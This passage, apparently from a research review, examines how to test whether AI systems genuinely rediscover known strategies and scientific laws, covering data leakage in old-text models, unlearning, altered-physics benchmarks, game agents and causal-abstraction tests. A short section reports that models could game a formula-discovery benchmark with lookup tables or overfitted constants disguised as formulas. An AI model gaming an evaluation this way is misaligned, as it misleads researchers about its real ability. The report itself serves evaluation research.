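| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column do not show that the training text is clean, because the models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoffs. Talkie recalled 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after. If leaked events are as easy to recall as the others, about 1.7% of the later events (0.9/53.3) are in its training text. The true share may be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, since a model can sometimes guess the details from the question.

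When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, talkie got no later events right. That test alone would not have detected talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt. An average over all events is also weak evidence about one famous discovery, because later editors are more likely to add a footnote about it than about an ordinary event.

### Why both outcomes are hard to read

If GPT-1900 failed to discover relativity, we would learn almost nothing about whether language models can make discoveries, because it does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. Those questions are in modern English, which may put it at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM both scored about four percentage points higher on a test of everyday common sense when the test was rewritten in period style. But that gain is small compared with the improvement GPT-1900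 would need to reason at the level of a research physicist.

Larger models would make failure more informative, but there is limited old text to train them on. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens. No old-text model larger than talkie seems to have appeared by October. That month, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on pre-1918 Polish text, named Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM as the larger projects, and both are smaller than talkie. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, complained that there was still too little ready-to-use historical text for very large models.

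Comparing Talkie with its twin can show how much worse a model does on ordinary tasks when it is trained on old text. We can't use the twin to test whether 13 billion parameters are enough to derive relativity, because its training data probably covers the theory. A better check would be to withhold some easier results from before the cutoff and ask Talkie to derive those first. If it could not derive a result that a good student of the time could have worked out, we would learn nothing new from its failure on relativity.

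If a model succeeded, we would have to ask whether leaked text, hints in the prompt or generous grading explained it. Present-day knowledge can also enter old-text models through modern language models, which often help train them to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers, and admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After training, an earlier version talked in bullet-point lists. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words.

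Graders can also misjudge the final answer. A sentence such as "gravity may be a property of space" sounds like general relativity to someone who knows the theory, but it predicts nothing. Requiring the model to produce a number it was not given, such as how much the Sun bends starlight, would make this mistake less likely. Graders can also be too strict. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism partly through a mechanical model of "molecular vortices", which physicists later discarded while keeping the equations. Someone checking Maxwell's early reasoning against a modern textbook might have marked it wrong.

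### Unlearning a result

Unlearning avoids the shortage of old text, because researchers could start with the strongest model available and remove only what it has learned about one result. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing a result together with its "forget-closure", which includes every statement and proof of the result, paraphrases, the intermediate steps that lead to it, and indirect routes by which the model could reconstruct it. The model would then have to derive the result from permitted axioms and tools.

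One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a short string of letters in a long text. The obvious method tries every starting position and may compare nearly the whole string each time. With a string of 1,000 letters and a text of a million, that could take almost a billion comparisons. Knuth–Morris–Pratt uses repetitions within the string to avoid going back over the text, and needs at most about two million comparisons. Both methods give the same answers, so Yang would also check how the running time grows. A fast program would not prove that the model had rediscovered Knuth–Morris–Pratt, because other fast methods exist.

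Yang outlined pilot experiments but did not run them. A major obstacle is that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Yang cites studies in which a little further training or a suitable prompt recovered supposedly forgotten material. If a model derived the result after unlearning, a sceptic could say some of the old knowledge had survived.

The forget-closure is also hard to define. A mathematical theorem follows from its axioms, so removing everything that leads to it would leave nothing to derive it from. Someone has to decide which steps the model may keep. If it keeps too many, the derivation is trivial, and if it keeps too few, it may fail only because the researchers damaged its ability to reason about the subject. Yang would check for damage with questions on unrelated subjects, but these could miss a problem confined to one area of mathematics. A better check would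 be to ask the model to prove a neighbouring theorem of similar difficulty that does not depend on the forgotten steps.

### Hiding the names and changing the laws

Disguising a known problem is much easier than making a model forget it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model which of two theories was a reinterpretation of existing ideas, in five cases such as relativity against Lorentz's ether theory. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48%, about chance, with the names replaced. It was still right every time on relativity with the names replaced, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called.

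Memory may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on two cases the researchers constructed as controls. The model is unlikely to have read about these cases, so meaningful names probably helped it in other ways too.

Changing the law itself goes further. Suppose gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to 35% of its original strength instead of 25%. A model that recited Newton's law would still correctly say that the force gets weaker, so a test would have to check the size of the change to catch the mistake.

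*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) found errors of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received 10 to 12 observations, in everyday language, from a world with unfamiliar physics. To pass, a model had to find the rules, state them precisely, and correctly predict what would happen in new situations.

| World | Runs passed |
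|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| "Decay World", with altered laws in four areas | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got the ratio wrong because they reverted to standard physics. This is good evidence that memory interfered with their reasoning. The pass rates are harder to interpret, since a model that passed each stage 74% of the time would pass all three only 40% of the time. The first two worlds are also more familiar than they look. Many books cover Aristotle's mechanics, and modern summaries often say that speed is proportional to force, which is close to F = mv.

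### Real and parallel worlds

In a larger study from September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 118 problems based on laws from current research in six disciplines and tested 14 language models on two versions of each. In the "real" version, the model received existing scientific data and tried to find a formula that fitted the data better than the published ones. In the "parallel" version, the researchers changed a published formula, usually by adding something to it, and built a simulator that followed the new law. The model chose which measurements to make and had to work out the hidden equation.

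The researchers first tested whether the models could recall the best published formula for each problem when given the names of the input and output variables but no data. All 14 models could recall it for 11 problems, and none could for 46.

In the parallel worlds, the models recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems and 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the complete hidden law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, whether or not the published formula was familiar. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the whole hidden law. Memory therefore seems to help with the familiar part of an equation but hardly at all with the new part. The best model, GPT-6, recovered the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those where no model remembered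 the published formula.

Models submitted their answers as Python programs, which could cheat by storing many measured values or by using so many adjustable constants that they fit almost anything, while still looking like formulas. In the real-data version, Huang and colleagues used another language model, which could run the code, to catch such answers. Those that failed received zero for scientific validity, however well they fitted the data.

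| Model | Score in parallel worlds | Real-data problems that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 72.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.4% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 1.7% |

Lookup tables were therefore uncommon, although Gemini 3.5 Flash's 9.3% amounts to 11 problems. A formula can pass the check and still be wrong. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

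The scores for the parallel worlds look higher than they should, because an answer with only the published form earned half marks. A system that returned the published formula every time would score 50%, and ten of the 14 models scored about that or less. GPT-6 scored 72.5%, which is good evidence that it can infer new structure from data.

It is weaker evidence that GPT-6 can find a law nobody would have guessed. AI agents proposed the hidden laws, and the selection favoured simple, physically plausible ones, which another language model might guess from general knowledge. In one example, the researchers added a term to a formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy waves lose as they travel through rock. Seismologists already use such terms. Asking each model to guess the hidden law without taking any measurements would show how often it could succeed by guessing alone.

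Huang and colleagues also told the models which variables mattered, much as BACON's designers chose its columns. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* distinguishes equations that summarise data from theories built on a new principle, such as relativity. The parallel worlds test for the first kind. A model could recover every hidden equation in them without having to question what space, time or force is, a step the 1911 test requires.

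## How the tests compare and what each can establish

Each claim of rediscovery has its own likely alternative explanations, so researchers have needed different tests. Changing a law of nature detects a model that repeats the old one, but it would reveal nothing about a Breakout agent that sends every ball to the same place. The last column of the table gives the part of each claim that remained supported after the most informative test.

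| Known strategy | First evidence | Most telling test | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling in Breakout | Agents opened tunnels in ordinary games | Boards with one brick left in a column | For PPO agents, a habit of aiming at one place |
| Watching the ball in Pong | Agents beat the built-in opponent | An opponent that stops after its return | For most agents, following the opponent's paddle |
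| Go corner sequences | The sequences appeared in self-play | A list of what the program received | Unaided discovery, by an unknown rule |
| Judging whether a Go group is safe | Play far above human level | An adversary that builds rings | Sound judgement of ordinary groups |
| Chess concepts | Probes could read them in AlphaZero | Replacing activations in a similar engine | Readable concepts in AlphaZero, some look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero |
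| Punishing undercutters | A price war after a forced price cut | New partners and exact best responses | High prices, and deterrence of simple undercuts within a pair |
| Bayes-optimal prediction | Almost optimal predictions | Translating the optimal agent's memory into the network's | The predictions, without a one-to-one match of states |
| Least squares | Matching predictions on familiar problems | Much larger hidden weights | One gradient step in a single linear layer |
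| Adding with angles | A formula that fitted the scores | Removing all but one circle | Numbers on circles, with a procedure that varies between networks |
| Kepler's and Newton's laws | A correct formula or accurate orbits | Retraining on new quantities | Orbits, and Newton's force only with substantial help |
| Published research results | Correct answers to research questions | The same problems with and without the web | Mostly retrieval with the web, a few proofs without it |
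| Published formulas | Models could recite them | Simulated worlds with altered laws | The complete new law in 42% of problems, for the best model |

Readers can't use the table to estimate how often such claims fail, because researchers are more likely to publish a test that had a surprising result, and most of the claims in the table are famous ones that attracted sceptics.

### What a run of agreements rules out

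Most of the first evidence was agreement in ordinary situations. Suppose a system faces n situations, drawn independently from some distribution, and agrees with the known strategy in all of them. If it disagrees at a rate q on that distribution, the chance of agreeing every time is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

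With n = 3,000, the upper limit on the departure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 decisions per game could still depart from the strategy about once every five games. The limit is too low if the situations are not independent. For example, if the 3,000 positions come from 60 games, and an agent that departs from the strategy in a game tends to do so throughout, the sample provides closer to 60 independent observations than 3,000. This raises the limit to about 5%.

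The sample provides no evidence about situations that the distribution never produces, and little about very rare ones. If a type of position comes up once in 100,000 moves, a sample of 3,000 moves has only a 3% chance of including it. An opponent who knows about the position can produce it in every game, as KataGo's adversary did with rings. The 3/n limit applies only to how often the system departs from the strategy under the sampled distribution, not to how much a departure harms its play or how often an opponent can provoke one.

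*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a finer measure of agreement. The researchers asked language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs by watching them play, and scored each reconstruction by its "action distance", the average difference between its actions and the hidden program's on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips where the program bets 100 counts as a much smaller error than folding. The best model closed 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one. But the researchers warn that rare states, or ones an adversary brings about, may matter more than their share of the average suggests.

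The 3/n limit also assumes that the strategy prescribes one action for each situation. If the strategy randomises, a single unexpected action doesn't refute the hypothesis that the agent follows it. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test for this case. The test samples actions from the hypothesised policy and checks whether the agent's real actions score unusually by comparison. It combines several scores because each can miss something. For example, a score based only on overall frequencies would not distinguish an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation from one that chooses among them at random with equal probability, even though each move in the rotation determines the next.

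Albrecht and Ramamoorthy stress that a model can fit the record of play well and still be incorrect. They also see it as a drawback that they only observe the agent, without steering it into situations that would reveal more about how it plays.

### Diagnostic cases

A diagnostic case rules out a particular rival explanation, such as a fixed aim in Breakout or a fixed value for the 7 point in backgammon, but only if someone has already thought of that explanation. When researchers knew only the clock procedure for modular addition, they had no reason to look for the sums on which the pizza procedure would fail.

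An automatic search can partly make up for this. Training the adversary to beat KataGo revealed that KataGo misjudged rings, without anyone having to guess this beforehand. However, such a search finds positions where the system loses, and these may not be the positions where it departs from the human rule. Researchers could look for departures directly by rewarding the adversary for reaching positions where the rule and the system choose different moves.

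Rahmani and colleagues measured how much it helps to choose the situations in which a hidden program is observed. The language models either only watched the program play or could also write up to five opponents per round to draw out informative behaviour. Writing opponents improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but mainly for the stronger models. DeepSeek v4 Pro reduced its average action distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5 from 0.16 to 0.15, while two smaller models gained nothing on average. One of the smaller models often wrote opponents that stood still.

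### Null models and positive controls

A null model, such as the random price tables or the untrained language models, shows whether a test is too easy to pass. An untrained system is a lenient null model because it lacks everything that training provides. If a trained system beats it, training made a difference, but that difference may not be the known strategy. A stricter null model would perform as well as the trained system without using the strategy. For the Breakout tests, this might be a hand-written agent that scores well by always aiming at the same column.

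Researchers also need a positive control, a system known to have the strategy, to show that the test is not too hard. The punishment rules that researchers wrote into price tables and the planetary oracle from which the formula search recovered Newton's law both served this purpose. The Breakout tests had no such control. An agent programmed to look for nearly finished tunnels, with the same imperfect aim as the learned agent, would have shown how quickly a tunneller can hit the last brick.

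### New partners

Changing an agent's partner rules out success that relies on habits the original pair learned together, as with the re-matched pricing agents. A partner from another training run shows whether separate runs lead to compatible behaviour, while a scripted partner, such as one that plays grim trigger, shows whether the agent responds sensibly to a particular threat. An agent could fail with both and still have had a working arrangement with its original partner.

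### Readable models of people and machines

In the tests so far, researchers compare a system with a strategy that people have stated. They can also compare it with what people do, by fitting a readable model to the behavior of each. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used records of 411 people, who made 129,087 choices in games of 300 rounds against 15 simple programs. Four language models from 2025 then played the same opponents for the same payoffs, with prompts based on the instructions people had received.

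A program-writing system called AlphaEvolve then searched for short Python programs that predict a player's next move. It rewarded programs for predicting well on games not used to fit them and for being easy to read. For each type of player, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The programs for people and for the strongest models had the same two parts. One keeps a running value for each move, given what both players did in the previous round. The other counts the opponent's past moves to predict the next one. Based on these shared parts alone, someone could have reported that language models had rediscovered the human way of playing.

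The tallies differ, though. The human program's tally only counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash keep separate counts for each preceding move, and the one for GPT 5.1 has a still larger tally. If an opponent rotates through rock, paper and scissors, the simple tally is useless because its three counts stay about equal, while the separate counts soon predict every move. The human program could still exploit the rotation through its running values.

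Wang and colleagues also tested each program on the other players, after adjusting its numerical settings to fit them. The human program predicted the language models worse than their own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. This is good evidence that the players differ in more than their settings, but weaker evidence about the procedures they use, because several programs of different complexity fitted almost equally well. The researchers themselves call the programs hypotheses.

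The human program also describes an average player. If only some of the 411 people kept separate counts, or if they tracked different patterns, a single program fitted to all of them might be simpler than the strategies many of them used. The researchers expect that expert players would use more sophisticated models of their opponents. Where there is enough data, fitting a program to each person would show how many people play like the language models.

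### Swapping values inside the network

Interventions on a network's internal values test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first, then z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and holds x + y at some internal location.

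To test this, we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace the value at that location with the value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 3 to 4 + 5 and outputs 12. If the network doesn't use that location, it still outputs 6. Researchers call this swap an "interchange intervention". The earlier experiments on ladders and chess puzzles used the same method, copying values from one board to another.

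An output of 12 would not show which two numbers the network had added first. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so swapping in any two of them raises the total by 6. If the second input is instead 4, 6, 9, the output is 13 if the location holds x + y, 15 if it holds x + z and 16 if it holds y + z. Interchange interventions therefore also need diagnostic cases. The full test covers every pair of inputs, which for single digits means a million swaps.

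If the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap, the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of the network. In general, let L be the network, H the algorithm, and τ a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. For each change i to the network there must be a matching change ω(i) to the algorithm such that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the state of the whole system after the change. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it. Several network states may translate into one state of the algorithm, so this is a looser requirement than Buller's one-to-one correspondence. A coin-predicting network whose memory also holds the order of the tosses could meet it.

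A real network's outputs rarely match the algorithm's after every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps after which they do, called "interchange intervention accuracy". Networks also tend to spread a quantity over many neurons. If x + y is present only in the combined values of two neurons, swapping either neuron alone will not transfer it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) instead transforms the network's values into new coordinates, swaps some of those, and transforms back. A training procedure searches for the coordinates that bring the outputs after swaps closest to the algorithm's.

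### Several explanations for one network

In 2025 two groups found that you can't always tell which procedure a system uses, even from perfect scores on such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This can be computed through different intermediate steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

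The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that held under every swap, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. Fewer than 2% of a larger set of trained networks had exactly one perfect match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

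The task may exaggerate the problem, because two binary inputs allow only four cases and so give rival algorithms few chances to disagree. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. Many still remained, and the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

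*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with the translation. It proves that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input.

Their experiments also used networks that could not do the task. In one sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm under test checks which of the two names comes up again and answers with the other. With a sufficiently flexible translation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A random model's internal values still carry information about the sentence. The translation can use that information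 to work out the answer and then find values that make the model produce it, so the score reflects what the translation learned rather than what the model does.

One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the score followed the model's real ability more closely during training. But they could not justify the restriction in principle, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways.

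*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem but replies that an algorithm can be an abstraction of a network without explaining it well. On this view, a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. In the paper's example, a child sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

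Sutter and colleagues had already run a test of this kind. They fitted the translation on sentences with one set of names, and it worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. Holding back some of the data at random would therefore not have exposed the problem. The test cases have to differ from the cases used for fitting in a way that should not matter to the algorithm.

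Méloux and colleagues mention a less strict response: several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't support the claim that a network follows the known rule instead of a rival, because a test that both rules pass does not favour either. Researchers making that claim should run the same search for the rival algorithm, with equally flexible translations, and publish both scores.

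### Performance and competence

Both this reply and the use of diagnostic cases depend on unfamiliar situations, where a failure can have more than one explanation. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do under particular conditions. A person who knows how to multiply may still get 4,817 × 3,962 wrong without paper. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A machine's strange failure may reflect a deep difference in underlying capacities or only a superficial one.

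Several of the systems in the table may have failed for superficial reasons. The Breakout agents may respond to gaps in the wall but aim badly, and a transformer may compute the right line but be unable to output such large numbers. Researchers can test these explanations by removing or loosening the suspected limit. A transformer still failed without the step that caps its output, and KataGo still failed with far more search, so those limits do not explain the two failures.

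The distinction becomes an excuse if researchers invoke it only after a failure, because they can always imagine some limit on performance. Geiger and colleagues take a stricter view of the child in their example, whom they assume can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child failed with arrows, they would conclude that the original test had missed the relevant competence, and that the child recognised sameness at best within a limited domain. The two positions are closer than they seem, because this conclusion depends on the child being able to tell the arrows apart. Researchers should first check that the system can perceive the new situation and carry out the required action. If it can do both and still fails, the failure counts against the claim that it has the general rule.

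### Human data on the same cases

Human experts also depart from the rules they state, so perfect agreement with a rule may be the wrong standard. Game theory recommends playing rock, paper, scissors at random, but people do not, so a network that learned to randomise would match the theory but not how people play. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure the human side of such comparisons more carefully.

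How often a system follows a known rule should be compared with how often experts who teach the rule follow it. Suppose the system follows it in 120 of 200 diagnostic positions, or 60%. If the experts follow it in 190 of the same positions, or 95%, the system has failed the test. If they follow it in only 130, or 65%, chance could easily produce the difference with samples of this size, and a standard that counts the system's result as a failure should count the experts' result as one too.

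Similar totals do not establish a similar procedure, because the system and the experts may depart from the rule in different positions. If they follow the rule 60% and 65% of the time and their departures are unrelated, they would both follow it in 39% of positions and both depart from it in 14%, matching in 53%. A match in 90% of positions would be much better evidence that they share something beyond the written rule, such as the same unstated exceptions. They might also depart from the rule together because its move looks bad to any competent player in some positions, so another strong program should go through the same test.

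Few of the cases come with human data on the altered situations. The Atari variations do, but the ring positions in Go have little beyond an expert's opinion, and neither paper on the Breakout tunnel boards reports any human data.
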